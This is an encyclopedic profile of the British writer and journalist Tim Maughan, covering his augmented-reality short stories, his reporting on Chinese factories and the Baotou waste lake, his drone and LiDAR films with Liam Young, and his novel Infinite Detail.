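# Tim Maughan, science-fiction author and technology journalist

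## Beginnings in Bristol and the self-published stories

Tim Maughan (born Glasgow, 1973) is a British fiction writer and technology journalist who now lives in Canada. He writes mostly near-future fiction, which is science fiction set a few years ahead and based on existing technology and politics. He wrote his first stories in Bristol, about augmented reality, which lays digital images over a person's view of the real world through a phone or glasses. He later reported from Chinese factories and container ships, and wrote a film for Liam Young, a speculative architect who uses films, stories and expeditions rather than buildings to study how technology changes places. His first novel, *Infinite Detail* (2019), returns to Bristol. He also writes for television and, according to his website, runs a consultancy that uses fiction to help organisations think about the future. Such work is usually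 called design fiction, and it can take the form of a short story, a film or a mock document.

Maughan came to fiction late. Worlds Without End's *Tim Maughan*, a profile from the year of his first book, describes a Bristol author who had put off writing for most of his life. Readers who knew him then knew him for his articles on Japanese animation and comics for Tor.com and Anime News Network. He was about 36 when he made his first sale, "Havana Augmented". SF Encyclopedia's *Maughan, Tim* lists its first publication as *Ergosphere*, a 2010 anthology that Rick Novy edited, while other records credit the magazine *M-Brane SF*. Both are correct, since *Ergosphere* was a special release of the magazine's twelfth issue, as Author Wars' *Ergosphere* notes. The 144-page paperback contained ten stories.

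Maughan then self-published *Paintwork* in the summer of 2011, with "Havana Augmented" as the last of its three stories. The paperback came out through CreateSpace, Amazon's print-on-demand service, so he did not have to pay for a print run. Apple Books lists the e-book at £1.99, with a release date of 27 June 2011 and Maughan as the publisher.

Maughan's self-published collection, *Paintwork*, became known through other writers' recommendations. The novelists Simon Ings and Gareth L. Powell supplied praise for the sales page. In November 2011 the novelist Cory Doctorow reviewed the book on Boing Boing, which brought it to a far larger readership. He called the stories "cyberpunk++", after the 1980s strand of science fiction about hackers, street life and overmighty corporations, and thought they treated real computers more plausibly than the originals had. The children's novelist Philip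 Reeve discovered the book at a reading at BristolCon, the local convention. In February 2013 Tor.com (now Reactor) reprinted the title story in full. By then Maughan had told people that a novel was coming. His Worlds Without End profile gives its title as *God's Switch* and describes it as a book about online protest and cyber-warfare due in 2012, but his website does not list it, and his first novel came out in 2019.

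### The three stories of *Paintwork*

Maughan's "Paintwork" (reprinted 2013) follows a graffiti artist called 3Cube over three nights in Bristol. The post-war tower blocks of Barton Hill, where he lives with his mother, are seventy years old, so the date is around 2030. The economy has failed, and refugees from North African famines share the harbour's luxury flats with squatters. Nearly everyone wears "spex", glasses that overlay the street with digital images. Each billboard carries a QR code, and a passer-by who looks at the code and blinks twice sees the advertisement burst out of the board. In the first scene, a Chinese cowgirl rides a giant can of Coca-Cola and strokes 3Cube's face.

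3Cube sprays a white square over the advertiser's code, then sprays a new code in black through a hand-cut stencil. Anyone who blinks at the board after that sees his picture instead. He uses "beetle juice", the only substance that sticks to the billboards' coating. It comes from "beetles", insect-like robots that live in the boards and repair them. 3Cube buys the juice from an old homeless man who keeps stolen beetles in rabbit hutches. A hacker named Tera, whom he has never met, hosts the pictures online and warns him when police are near.

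He plans a trilogy on three Coca-Cola boards, in which the Barton Hill towers turn into a child's drawing full of flowers, then a dinosaur in a jungle, then cliffs above a calm sea. He wants an audience outside the graffiti scene, and one office worker who stops on the way to work means more to him than any amount of online chatter. On the first morning he finds a small crowd at the board, but none of them is wearing spex, and a young woman who stops to join them pushes hers up onto her forehead. Overnight somebody has covered the board with a real painting in black and white, a bleak version of his scene with Coca-Cola bombs falling on the towers.

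3Cube blames Tera, who invites him round to prove his innocence. Tera uses a wheelchair because a train severed his spine when he was a teenage graffiti artist running from a police raid. He has spent twelve years on a National Health Service waiting list for the treatment that would let him walk. 3Cube next accuses Artefackt, an old friend who has taken corporate commissions. Artefackt denies it and says augmented reality is finished anyway, disposable noise that anyone can copy and everyone forgets. On the third night, 3Cube hides on a supermarket roof and watches two of the billboard's own beetles crawl out and print the new picture line by line.

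By the time 3Cube reaches the harbour, police are wheeling Tera away. 3Cube says he understands that the black-and-white paintings were a protest against digital clutter, in favour of something that lasts. Tera tells him it was only about money. JCDecaux, the billboard company, feared losing the Coca-Cola contract because people in spex now look at their own content. It hired Tera to stage a mystery that would draw attention back to the billboards, and the deal required a victim with a reputation. Tera's fee will pay for his spine. 3Cube still takes to heart the artistic argument that Tera never meant to make. He goes home with two cans of car paint, one black and one white, clears his bedroom wall and starts to spray.

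"Paparazzi" is also set in Bristol. John Smith, a documentary maker who had one brief success, is broke and out of work. He edits many hours of recorded game play into films, usually critical ones. Powerful players of a huge online role-playing game hire him to enter it and get compromising footage of a rival faction. kateofmind, a reviewer on the reading site StoryGraph, says the target is a world-famous professional player who is testing unreleased parts of the game. Doctorow especially liked the story's treatment of gold-farming, in which people, often in poor countries, play games for wages and sell what they collect to richer players. Reeve liked "Paparazzi" least of the three stories, though he attributed that to never having played computer games.

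In "Havana Augmented" two young Cubans, largely cut off from the world's gaming culture by their country's policies and firewalls, get hold of a pirated game about giant fighting robots. They rewrite it so that anyone wearing spex sees the robots at full size in the real streets of Havana. Reeve (2012), in *Tim Maughan's 'Paintwork'*, compared the pair with the earlier Cubans who kept 1950s American cars running. Word gets out, foreign business arrives, and the Communist Party adopts the game as part of its plan to open up the economy. The story builds to a tournament against one of the most powerful organisations in the world, with both the pair's pride and the nation's at stake. According to kateofmind, the government has failed to foresee that people with spex can also see advertisements, and that it is hard to teach people to hate capitalism while they admire a Coca-Cola display the size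 of a city.

The Worlds Without End profile lists the book's themes as art, celebrity and globalisation, which are hard to separate in the stories. 3Cube is worth vandalising because he is famous. Smith lives off another man's fame. The Cubans' skill has no official value until foreigners with money take an interest in it. Reeve saw the same plot in all three stories, "a talented young person who is trapped or tricked" by corporate interests with little use for the talent itself. That fits, though "Paintwork" is more complicated, because the trickster is another gifted artist, who does it to get an operation that the state has failed to give him for twelve years. Reeve also refused to call the book dystopian. He argued that dystopias replace the real world with a worse but simpler one, whereas Maughan's future is "just like the present only more so".

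### "Limited Edition" and the award nominations

Short biographies of Maughan credit him with a British Science Fiction Association nomination, some for "Havana Augmented" and some for "Limited Edition". Both stories were nominated, but the nomination means a good deal more for "Limited Edition" because it reached the shortlist. Members of the association first nominate any work they like, and the most popular works go on to the shortlist. On 14 January 2011 Vector (2011), the association's journal, listed every story of 2010 that at least one member had nominated, which included "Havana Augmented" and about seventy others. Vector published a shortlist of four stories three days later, without "Havana Augmented". "Limited Edition" was on the shortlist for 2012, as Locus' *2012 BSFA Shortlist* (2013) records. It lost to Ian Sales's novella *Adrift on the Sea of Rains*.

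"Limited Edition" appeared in the magazine *Arc* in September 2012. It opens with an advertisement in which a mile-high figure named Eugene Sureshot strides across a wasteland, and cities and mountains spring up wherever his trainers touch the ground. A young man called Grids sees the advertisement through his spex and cannot forget it. He has no money, which makes him "irrelevant, an outsider" where he lives. When he hears that a shop at Avonmeads, a Bristol retail park, has the shoes in stock weeks before they go on sale, he gathers his friends inside a deserted online fantasy game to plan a raid. In "Paintwork", 3Cube wears Eugene Sureshot Nikes two sizes too small to fool software that recognises people by their walk.

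They also run the raid as a game, under rules called Smash/Grab that forbid hurting anyone, especially staff and bystanders. Friends set up servers and appoint administrators, and news of the raid spreads on Twitter. A crowd watches through their own spex as the raiders unlock achievements and multiply their scores. The raid quickly gets out of hand. Comments from rich and poor onlookers interrupt the narrative.

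Niall Alexander, reviewing the story for Reactor, read it in light of the English riots of August 2011, in which five people died and police made more than three thousand arrests. He had watched them on television and could see no reason for them. The story offers one, because the raid gives Grids and his friends an audience and a score, and so some of the importance that the advertisement attached to the shoes. Alexander found himself hoping they would get away with it. Deighton (2013), in *BSFA Awards 2012 Short Stories*, was less enthusiastic and found the street dialect strained and the closing twist predictable.

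### Stories that date

Fiction this close to current products can go stale within a few years. Even in praising *Paintwork*, Ings said it "ought to have no shelf-life whatsoever". An interviewer raised the problem with Maughan in 2013, in a conversation excerpted in Technoccult's *Interview with #Burgerpunk and Paintwork Author Tim Maughan* (#Burgerpunk is another of his short stories). "I don't mind getting things wrong," Maughan said, and he cited the films *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Outland*. Several films of that era filled space with vast, dirty mining platforms because industry was building vast oil platforms in the North Sea in the 1970s and 1980s. If people ever mine other worlds, he said, they will need much sleeker technology than that. The films got the future wrong but are still worth watching as a record of what their makers saw around them.

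He applied this to himself unprompted. He thought QR codes were already going out of fashion, probably because they were so easy to hack, which was the premise of "Paintwork". A reader commenting under Doctorow's review had mentioned a radio report of criminals pasting their own codes over other people's. He was wrong about their decline too, since QR codes came back into wide use during the pandemic of 2020.

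A wrong guess makes a good historical document only if the writer saw the present clearly, which is not true of plenty of dated science fiction. "Paintwork" meets this condition because its plot does not depend on the barcode. The story needs an advertiser that is losing people's attention and an artist whose name can win some back, but it could use any other way of linking a wall to a picture. Maughan has held to his defence since. He told Good Trouble's *Infinite Detail* (2020) that science fiction "isn't really about the future, it's about the present."

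In *Watching Paint Die* (2013), a talk at the Sonic Acts festival, Maughan gave a first look at an augmented-reality work of his own about media, perception, austerity and social class.

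## Reporting from factories and ships, and the films with Liam Young

By the mid-2010s Maughan was working as a freelance journalist in New York. His portfolio from those years describes him as New York contributing editor for Culture Lab, the culture section of New Scientist. He also wrote for BBC Future, the BBC's science and technology features site, and Motherboard, Vice's technology site. His subjects included Chinese dams, military drones, internet-connected shipping containers and an exhibition on forty years of New York graffiti. He interviewed the architect Liam Young for the Sonic Acts festival.

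Maughan had already written fiction about badly paid work. "Zero Hours" follows Nicki, a 19-year-old shop worker in the London of 2023, who has no employer and bids against others each morning for that day's shifts. Gizmodo's *A short story about 2023 London, where temps bid on hourly jobs* reprints the opening. At 7.14 Nicki is in bed with a charity-shop tablet. Starbucks is offering four hours at Oxford Circus, but she cannot apply without a "Barista badge", so she cuts her hourly rate almost to nothing to win a kitchen shift at Pret a Manger, a sandwich chain. Other contractors have advised her online to take any job in a place that serves coffee and charm her way onto the machine. Nicki needs the badge to earn a living, but it otherwise works much like the achievements that the raiders unlock in "Limited Edition".

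An early example of Maughan's design fiction is the story he wrote for Future Londoners, a project in which the engineering firm Arup, the innovation charity Nesta and others invented ten characters who would be living in London in 2023. Morrison reported on the project in *The Future faces of urban Britain* (2013), about a year before Maughan went to China.

### Backwards along the supply chain

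In the summer of 2014 Maughan joined an expedition by Unknown Fields, a travelling design studio that traces where goods and materials come from. Young runs it with the architect Kate Davies. They met at the Architectural Association, a London architecture school, and started the studio in 2008, according to Ponsford's *From gold mines to cargo ships*. They usually invite journalists, designers and architects along, as Protein's *Into the unknown* explains. This time they worked backwards along a supply chain, meaning the mines, factories, ships, ports and software that turn raw material into goods in a shop. Davies and Young's book of the journey, *A World Adrift*, describes a route from a container ship through wholesalers and manufacturers to a lake of industrial waste in Inner Mongolia.

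Dan Williams, who also travelled with the studio, described the sea leg between South Korea, China and Taiwan in *Postcards From A Supply Chain*. The shipping company Maersk does not normally take passengers on its cargo ships, but it let four of the party aboard the Maersk Seletar. Williams recalls in How We Get To Next's *Last Voyage* that they had to provide medical results, vaccination certificates and criminal record checks. The captain, who had started his career as a teenager, was about to retire and planned to leave the ship with them in Hong Kong. Maughan wrote about the shipping network for the BBC in "The Invisible Network That Keeps the World Running". Dependence on that network is important in *Infinite Detail*, where trade collapses along with the internet.

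He also visited Yiwu, a city near Shanghai whose factories and wholesale markets supply more than 60 per cent of the world's Christmas decorations. His BBC article opens with him lost inside the market, where he has not seen daylight for three hours. The visit led to the short story "Four Days of Christmas" (2014). Vice's online fiction magazine Terraform published it on Christmas Eve, and a year's-best anthology reprinted it. The story "Special Economic Zone" also came out of the expedition.

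### Two factories in Shenzhen

Maughan described the next part of the journey in Vice's *The Changing Face of Shenzhen, the World’s Gadget Factory*. Shenzhen was a fishing port of 300,000 people until 1979, when China made it a special economic zone, an area that attracts foreign manufacturers with low taxes and cheap labour. By the time he visited, it had more than 15 million people. Maughan repeated an estimate that the city makes 90 per cent of the world's consumer electronics. That figure is doubtful, because a caption from the same expedition, reproduced in *Unknown Fields Division* (Tsionki, 2022), gives it as the share for the whole surrounding province of Guangdong.

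The first factory he describes belonged to TCL, one of the world's largest television makers. It employed 10,000 people, 3,000 of them living on site, and assembled 160 televisions an hour from parts made elsewhere in the city. The group saw a gleaming white museum of television, then looked down through windows at a clean, bright production line, where young workers wore QR codes on the backs of their T-shirts. Average pay was about 3,000 yuan ($484) a month. Employees worked eight-hour shifts six days a week and could do a second shift the same day, which the company's spokeswoman said was optional. She also said that hard workers could be promoted off the production line. When Davies asked whether she had started there herself, she laughed and said, "Of course not."

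Yuwei, the second factory, had fewer than 200 workers. It made tracking units for bus dashboards. The units combine satellite positioning with feeds from cameras and sensors. The production line was hot and dark and smelled of sweat and solder. Workers, many of whom looked like teenagers, took components off a slow conveyor belt, plugged them in to test them and put them back. The shifts were the same as at TCL, but most people earned 2,000 yuan a month, a third less than the TCL average. When the bell rang for dinner, they queued in single file, walked through metal detectors and had their faces scanned before they could leave. The dormitory was two minutes away. Davies was struck by how bare the rooms were, with little in them besides a chair, some shoes and a bunk without a mattress.

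Maughan used Yuwei to attack a belief common in the international maker movement, that building your own electronics is more ethical than buying from Apple or Samsung. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, had visited Shenzhen the year before and praised its factories for making American hardware start-ups possible. Maughan suspected that Ito had received better treatment as a guest. In Maughan's view, makers can buy cheap components only because the people who produce them work in worse conditions and for less money than employees of the big brands.

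Two guided visits are not enough to establish that. TCL showed the group little more than its visitor centre and a canteen, while at Yuwei they walked the factory floor and entered the dormitories. Maughan was therefore comparing what TCL chose to show visitors with the places where Yuwei's staff worked and slept, and he does not describe the rooms of the 3,000 people who lived at TCL. Yuwei's product, bus equipment, is also quite different from the parts that hobbyists buy. And the article begins with Foxconn, which assembles products for Apple and Sony in a Shenzhen plant notorious for suicides, protests and riots, so having a famous customer does not guarantee decent conditions.

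The production figures are also hard to reconcile. At 160 televisions an hour, a plant running day and night would make 1.4 million a year, but TCL made 18 million in all, so the hourly rate may describe a single line. Maughan warns that reliable figures are hard to get in China. Despite these problems, his reporting still supports a narrower version of his argument. One grim workshop is enough to show that a small supplier isn't necessarily ethical, but showing that small suppliers are usually worse would take evidence from many more factories.

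Davies was more optimistic about the same small companies. She expected mass production to move inland as property prices rose, and thought Shenzhen's future lay with "the many, the small, and the agile". Maughan ends the article with her view and does not try to reconcile it with his account of the dormitory.

He was more interested in what would happen as Chinese wages rose. Shenzhen's factories had recently raised pay to stop workers from going home to the countryside, where earnings were also rising. TCL had responded to higher costs by opening plants abroad, including one in Poland, which had fourteen special economic zones of its own. Maughan, who mistakenly calls Poland a eurozone country, points out that some workers in those zones reportedly earned as little as €350 a month, less than the average at TCL in Shenzhen at the exchange rates of the time.

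### The lake at Baotou

The expedition ended at Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia that refines rare earths, seventeen metals used in magnets, screens and many other components. Maughan described the visit to ABC News in 2015, in an interview that East Idaho News carried as *Toxic Lake of Black Sludge in China Is the Result of Mining*. The city stank of sulphur, and the group wore paper masks. They drove along an unguarded dirt road and climbed a black mound three or four storeys high. On the other side was a lake of black sludge, with hundreds of pipes pouring in more. Refinery workers would not discuss the environmental effects when Maughan asked, according to Business Insider's *The world's lust for new technology is creating a 'hell on Earth'*.

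His story spread quickly, and some outlets got details wrong. ABC News gave the lake a diameter of 5.5 miles, which would make its area about six times the four square miles that The New York Times reported in *China has paid a high price for its dominance in rare earths* (July 2025). Business Insider put the lake 75 miles outside Baotou, probably confusing it with the Bayan Obo mine, which is 80 miles to the north.

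Later reporting confirms the essentials. The lake, the Weikuang Dam, dates from the 1950s and has no waterproof lining. The New York Times found that in winter and spring the lake dries out and the wind carries off dust containing lead, cadmium and traces of radioactive thorium, while in the rainy season poisoned water seeps into the ground. In BBC News' *Poisoned water and scarred hills* (2025), the geographer Julie Klinger said that in the decades before 2010, nearby villagers suffered arsenic poisoning, as well as bone and joint deformities from fluoride in their water.

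Maughan blamed consumers for the lake, telling ABC News that it was created by "our lust for things like smartphones", along with televisions and green technology. This is too simple, because the New York Times reports that rare-earth waste is only part of the sludge, mixed into an enormous volume of waste from iron ore. Baogang, the state-owned company that runs the complex, was also making steel for Chinese tanks in the 1950s, decades before smartphones existed.

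Maughan's explanation of why the rare-earth industry settled in China is better supported. In a BBC article quoted in *China's 'Hell On Earth' Mineral Refineries*, he attributed it less to geology than to the country's willingness to accept environmental damage that others would not. China produced about 90 per cent of the world's neodymium, a metal used in magnets, with only about 30 per cent of the reserves. The New York Times gives a similar explanation, reporting that rare-earth mines and processing plants elsewhere closed in the 1990s as rules tightened. Geology still matters, because the Bayan Obo district holds about half of the world's rare-earth supply.

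Maughan admitted to wanting the gadgets as much as anyone. In the short term he proposed making devices last at least five years, and in the long term he wanted cleaner production and better treatment of the workers. Keeping a phone longer would not reduce the demand for rare earths from wind turbines and electric cars, which he also mentioned, and that demand has grown. Chatham House's *The rare earths race risks environmental disaster* (2026) is mostly about production, and proposes tying public money and guaranteed minimum prices to environmental standards. Only 17 per cent of rare-earth producers met the main international standard for storing mining waste in 2024.

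Baotou has changed since Maughan saw it. By June 2025 the authorities had reinforced the banks of the lake, dug a moat to catch leaks and moved the nearest residents away. The smog had gone, but the sludge was still there. The lake had also become much harder to report on. Eight carloads of police and company guards stopped a New York Times team on a public road, and officials held the journalists for two hours and told them the lake was a business secret.

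Unknown Fields brought some of the sludge home and used it to make three vases. Each contains the amount of waste created by making one smartphone, one laptop or one cell of a car battery. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London exhibited them in 2015.

That year Maughan also won a Seahorse Award as Supply Chain Journalist of the Year, according to his website. The Seahorse Club, a London association, gives its prizes to reporters who cover freight, shipping and logistics. Adweek's *This Journalism Prize Is Shaped Like a Seahorse* (2015) names an assistant editor of *Container Management* magazine among the other winners. Maughan later wrote a column about large, complex systems for the online magazine OneZero.

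### *In the Robot Skies*

Maughan and Young later made two short films, *In the Robot Skies* and *Where the City Can't See*, with machines normally used to watch or measure cities. Both premiered in the autumn of 2016, though HOLO's *The MUTEK Recorder* dates them to 2018 and 2019 respectively.

*In the Robot Skies* lasts ten minutes and cost $10,000, according to its makers' entry on FilmFreeway, a festival submissions site. It is set in a near-future London where drones patrol the council estates as flying security cameras. Police orders confine two teenagers, Jazz and Tamir, to their tower blocks, and the drones keep them apart. They write notes in biro, ball them up and send them across in a drone they have hacked and decorated. They fall in love this way, while running around the towers to avoid the patrols.

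The audience sees all of this through drone cameras. Engineers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed a group of camera drones for the film and programmed each with its own rules for moving and framing shots, according to Artefact Festival's *In the Robot Skies. A Drone Love Story*. The makers call it the first narrative film shot entirely by autonomous drones. The word "autonomous" needs some qualification, since people wrote the rules and The Dots, a site where creative workers post their projects, credits Vini Curtis as director of photography.

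Young directed and Maughan wrote the script, though FilmFreeway lists Young as a second writer. The film opened on an IMAX screen at the London Film Festival on 8 October 2016, with the electronic musician Forest Swords playing the score live. Electronic Beats' *Forest Swords Meets Drones In The Robot Skies* found no clear plot and credited only the music with holding together the sudden changes of place and viewpoint. The story is hard to convey in pictures, because a patrol drone can show two people being kept apart much more easily than it can show what they feel.

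### *Where the City Can't See*

Their second film draws more directly on what Maughan had seen in China. It is set in the Detroit Economic Zone, a part of the city that China owns and controls. A group of young car factory workers spend one night crossing the zone in a driverless taxi. According to Noorderlicht's *Where the City Can't See*, they are looking for a rave in a derelict factory that is not on the taxi's map. By night they belong to an underground community whose members wear camouflage and masks designed to defeat facial recognition, which Yuwei's workers had to pass to go to dinner.

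Young shot the film with the kind of laser scanner that driverless cars use to navigate. It sweeps a beam over its surroundings and records the shapes as points, so people and buildings look grainy and half transparent. The scanner cost $100,000, according to Metropolis' *Shot on LiDAR, a Short Film Examines the Contradictions of Urban Surveillance*, and within five years Apple was selling a phone with a small version inside. Maughan told the magazine that traditional science-fiction writers take "near future" to mean thirty to fifty years, but he had limited himself to five.

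Production began in 2015 in Grizedale Forest in Cumbria, where visitors could watch the crew record the scenes set in nature. The arts organisation Abandon Normal Devices produced the film with Young. Its page *Where The City Can’t See* dates the Detroit shoot to 2016 and the premiere to 12 November that year, in a former glass company's headquarters in St Helens. FilmFreeway's *Where the City Can't See* gives a completion date of March 2017, which may refer to a later version. It credits Maughan as the sole writer and Young as director, and Young also worked on the costumes. The Detroit musician Sherard Ingram, known as DJ Stingray, provided the soundtrack.

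Maughan and the architecture critic Ashley Schafer differ on how much hope the film allows. Maughan thought Detroit's decline had left people somewhere to hide. The billionaire Dan Gilbert owned more than 100 buildings downtown and had over 500 cameras there, but Maughan told Metropolis that many other parts of the city were "hidden by the fact that they've been abandoned". Schafer saw a city where nothing can be hidden, because the scans show through walls and bodies, although she also thought that people evade the scanner as their outlines dissolve. The film's technique works against Maughan's reading, because the plot depends on a place the machines have missed, but the audience can see that place only through a machine's scans.

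Less than two weeks after the premiere, Terraform published another story about Asian manufacturing in America, "Flyover Country" (2016), in which Foxconn has moved its iPhone factories to the United States. The narrator, a worker there, believes that "given half a chance Foxconn would replace us all". Turn and Work's *Publication* reprints the passage. The company keeps the workers to avoid losing the benefits that the President promised it for coming. In July 2017 Foxconn and President Trump announced a heavily subsidised factory in Wisconsin, which was supposed to employ up to 13,000 people but never came close to that number.

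## Infinite Detail, a novel about the end of the internet

Maughan began working seriously as a journalist only after his 2014 trip to China, which he wrote about for the BBC, and he soon found journalism limiting. He told Good Trouble that having to appear factual and objective kept him from expressing what he felt about the factories and the ecological damage, so he turned to science fiction to express it. His first novel, *Infinite Detail*, is about the internet stopping for good and the supply chain failing with it. MCD, an imprint of the New York publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published it on 5 March 2019. The title may come from "Paintwork", which mentions Bristol's "infinite detail of urban decay", as Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* noted.

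In an interview with Publishers Weekly, Maughan traced the book to Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, and to Anonymous, a loose movement of online activists. He suddenly felt that the networks everyone depends on might not be permanent. This idea led him to create the Croft, a district of Bristol that has cut itself off from the commercial internet. He told Annalee Newitz, in *“Infinite Detail” Imagines an Apocalypse Many of Us Long For*, that the biggest influence on the Croft was the Berlin-based artist Julian Oliver, who built a remote-controlled tank that blocks every wifi network within range.

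The Croft is also based on a real place. Stokes Croft is a countercultural part of central Bristol that borders St Pauls, a district best known for its Afro-Caribbean residents, according to Salon Futura's *Infinite Detail*. A local anarchist and community group calls itself the People's Republic of Stokes Croft, and Maughan borrowed the name for the people who run his version.

The Croft's residents block the internet but have their own network, the Flex, according to Thornton (2019), in *INFINITE DETAIL by Tim Maughan (Book Review)*. Maughan's description of the Croft to Publishers Weekly as "totally tech-free" is therefore not quite accurate. Rushdi Mannan, known as Rush, designed the Flex. His free software lets people's spex, the same augmented-reality glasses as in "Paintwork", connect directly to one another rather than through a company's servers.

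### Before and After

The chapters alternate between "Before", in 2026, and "After", ten years later. "Before" centres on Rush, who flies to New York to meet Scott, a boyfriend he knows only online. Border officers at the airport single out Rush, a British-Pakistani hacker on a watchlist, and beat him when he tries to use his glasses. Scott's rich friends appal Rush. At one of their parties, a trader cheerfully admits that nobody understands the markets any more.

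Rush then drags Scott to a Black Lives Matter protest in Times Square, where police drones watch the crowd. The power fails, the giant screens go dark, and for a moment everyone is euphoric. This is the first in a series of blackouts that take down the whole internet. In *Dance Apocalyptic*, his review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Moro (2019) points out that every photograph, message and video call that made up Rush's relationship was online. Rush knows the internet's inner workings better than almost anyone in the book, but he cannot find Scott even though they are in the same city.

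"After" opens in a shop in the Croft, where 14-year-old Mary draws the faces of the dead. She has visions of people who were in Stokes Croft around the time of the crash, and bereaved families come to her hoping for contact. A customer called Janet asks her every day to tell a dead man named Mark that his dad is sorry, and Mary explains again that Mark can't hear her. Her visions turn out to be digital traces of the district's recent past, left over from the old surveillance.

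Tyrone, a young musician, keeps Mary company in the shop and plays his cassettes there. He is too young to have known the internet except as a legend. Most recent music existed only as files and was lost with them, so he collects what survives on tape, above all jungle, the fast, bass-heavy dance music of the early 1990s with roots in Jamaican sound systems. He has to find old equipment before he can make new music. Maughan told Good Trouble that he had been thinking of the critic Mark Fisher, who wrote about nostalgia for futures that never arrived, and Tyrone's tapes evoke much of that nostalgia.

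Grids runs the Croft's black market and protects Mary. He appeared earlier in "Limited Edition", as the penniless young man who organises a raid on a trainer shop. He has real power now that the state has gone from the district, and Skiffy and Fanty thought him the only character trying to rebuild society, though by questionable means. He tells Mary that people need celebrities and that she should give them what they want.

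Anika Bernhardt, an artist who founded the People's Republic with Rush and others, connects the two periods. She has spent years fighting the Land Army, the military force that controls much of Britain, and returns to Bristol looking for old technology that might help. There she recognises one of the Land Army's senior men, who also wants something from Mary, and has to decide whether to kill him.

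### How the crash reaches Bristol

The crash starts when a hacker group called Dronegod$ releases a virus that spreads through everything connected to the internet. Grids guesses that the hackers found or stole it and never fully understood it. The damage goes well beyond websites because, as Thornton notes, banks, international trade and the emergency services all depend on the same networks. In Grids's account, the global economy "didn't so much collapse as vanish". An importer who wants socks from China, for example, needs a bank to send the money and a port that can find one container among thousands. Without them, there is little point in loading the ship.

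The container ports stop operating, and Rush later sees them abandoned from the deck of the Dymaxion, a container ship that his friend Simon has turned into a floating laboratory and art school. In the opening chapter, set in Bristol and reprinted on the publisher's page for the novel, Janet's trousers are too short to hide the bloodstained bandages she wears on her feet "because the ships carrying socks from China and India stopped coming". She gives Mary broken crayons and empty pen tubes, which have become precious because nobody can replace them.

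Other goods have run out in the same way. Looters emptied most of Cabot Circus, the city's big shopping centre, long ago. One of the few things still for sale there is a stock of old televisions and tapes, under a sign warning that thieves will be shot. People patch their clothes for decades and roast seagulls over oil drums. Medicine is so scarce that Anika's driver is old at 45. In Wales, the remnants of the army force people to work the land to produce food. Mary draws her portraits on the back of Land Army recruitment posters.

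Splice Today's *Crash Worship* (2019) found this hard to believe. Its reviewer, who was an adult before the web existed, remembered life then as better than Maughan's future and asked why nobody had restored landlines or television in all that time. The comparison is not quite fair, because a shop in 1985 had paper records, a stockroom and suppliers who worked the same way. By 2026 those are gone, along with many of the factories that once made socks in Britain. Their loss explains the shortages better than the lack of broadcasts, since a basic radio transmitter is not hard to build. The reviewer also found the future too comfortable in places, and asked who was looking after the nuclear power stations.

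### Surveillance, sabotage and opting out

Before Dronegod$ switch off the internet, they post a message making the case against it. They write that they once loved it and hoped to start a revolution there, but found that they had never owned the places where they met, and that their arguments had become entertainment and their leaders celebrity brands. They add that the inhuman intelligence films had warned about did arrive, but spent its time "finding the best ways to sell us stuff". Electra Pritchett, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons in 2020, kept wondering whether they were right.

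A less dramatic example is Frank, who lives by collecting cans in New York and returning them for the deposit. The city has installed bins that scan each can and credit the deposit to whoever bought the drink, so the cans Frank collects are now worthless to him. Rush waves an antenna over them to reset their electronic tags, and Frank thinks Rush is mad. Maughan knew collectors like Frank from his time in Brooklyn, and thought a "smart city", which runs its services through sensors and software, would remove such people in the name of efficiency. He told Architexturez that these systems turn digital divides into physical ones.

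Frank's trouble also shows how little a person can achieve by logging off, since he never joined the network that ruins him. Maughan told Publishers Weekly that leaving Facebook or going back to a simpler phone sounded "extremely positive" to him, but he doubted that many people could do it. Uber drivers, journalists and music producers depend on the platforms for work and cannot simply quit.

With the Croft, he tries to imagine a way round this by having people leave together and build a replacement. It works for a while, and when the crash comes their isolation gives them some protection. But because the Croft still functions, it attracts people from places that don't. According to Cleveland Review of Books' *So You Want a Revolution* (2019), newcomers arrive in waves, and their need for food and shelter soon matters more than artistic freedom. The district then becomes a battleground between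 the government and a band of outlaws who have no chance of winning. Raven (2021), in *Infinite Detail by Tim Maughan*, adds that the Croft was never as independent as it looked, because its fashionable culture of graffiti and drum'n'bass came from poorer neighbours whom it mostly ignored.

Sabotage has the opposite fault to opting out because it disconnects everyone, whether they want it or not. Grids has seen the results and calls it irresponsible. Many people died, and gangsters like him or the Land Army took charge afterwards. Maughan considered Rush "naive rather than paranoid". He thought revolution might be the right answer to an all-powerful technological state, but only with some idea of what comes next. He compared acting without one to Brexit, when Britain voted to leave the European Union without knowing how it would trade or where its food would come from.

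Maughan was unsure how to end the book until he read "Against Activism", an essay by the writer and organiser Astra Taylor. She distinguishes activism, which can be as brief as one protest, from organising, which takes years of patient and often local work. Anika has learned this by the end of the novel: "It's not enough to just take power away from those in charge."

Allan, a novelist and critic, admired Maughan for refusing to take sides. That is true of the argument over the internet, in which Dronegod$ have the best lines, but Maughan is much harder on what they did about it. In the epilogue, soldiers from the Movement, a revolutionary group, seize a data centre in New Jersey whose files survived the crash. Their commander calls the data slavery and wants all of it wiped. Rush is also in a New Jersey data centre, searching the servers for any trace of Scott. He spent years keeping data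 about the Croft's people out of such places, and now he needs one to have kept a record. More hopefully, the Flex still works, and networks built from the ground up in the same way are beginning to appear in other cities.

### Reception and awards

Most reviewers placed the novel between cyberpunk and post-apocalyptic fiction. Maughan preferred to call it "more like an alternate present", though he added that this might be true of all fiction. He told Publishers Weekly that an editor would have laughed at self-driving cars ten years earlier, and that novels which ignore technology now strike him as dishonest. He also disliked the word "dystopian", because what one person calls a dystopia may be ordinary life for someone else. Pritchett partly agreed that the novel described the present, writing that the tagged cans did not exist yet but that too much of what Rush finds in New York already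 did.

When Pritchett first read the book in 2019, her main reservation was that it paid too little attention to climate change. She later answered this herself, recalling that a hundred companies account for 71 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions and arguing that a world without global trade should therefore warm slowly enough for people to adapt. Raven similarly argued in the book's defence that Maughan writes about the machine that causes the warming instead of the warming itself. The book's mines, ports and power stations support Raven's argument. Pritchett's is more doubtful, because SF Encyclopedia describes the planet after the crash as largely in the hands of far-right governments that are wrecking it.

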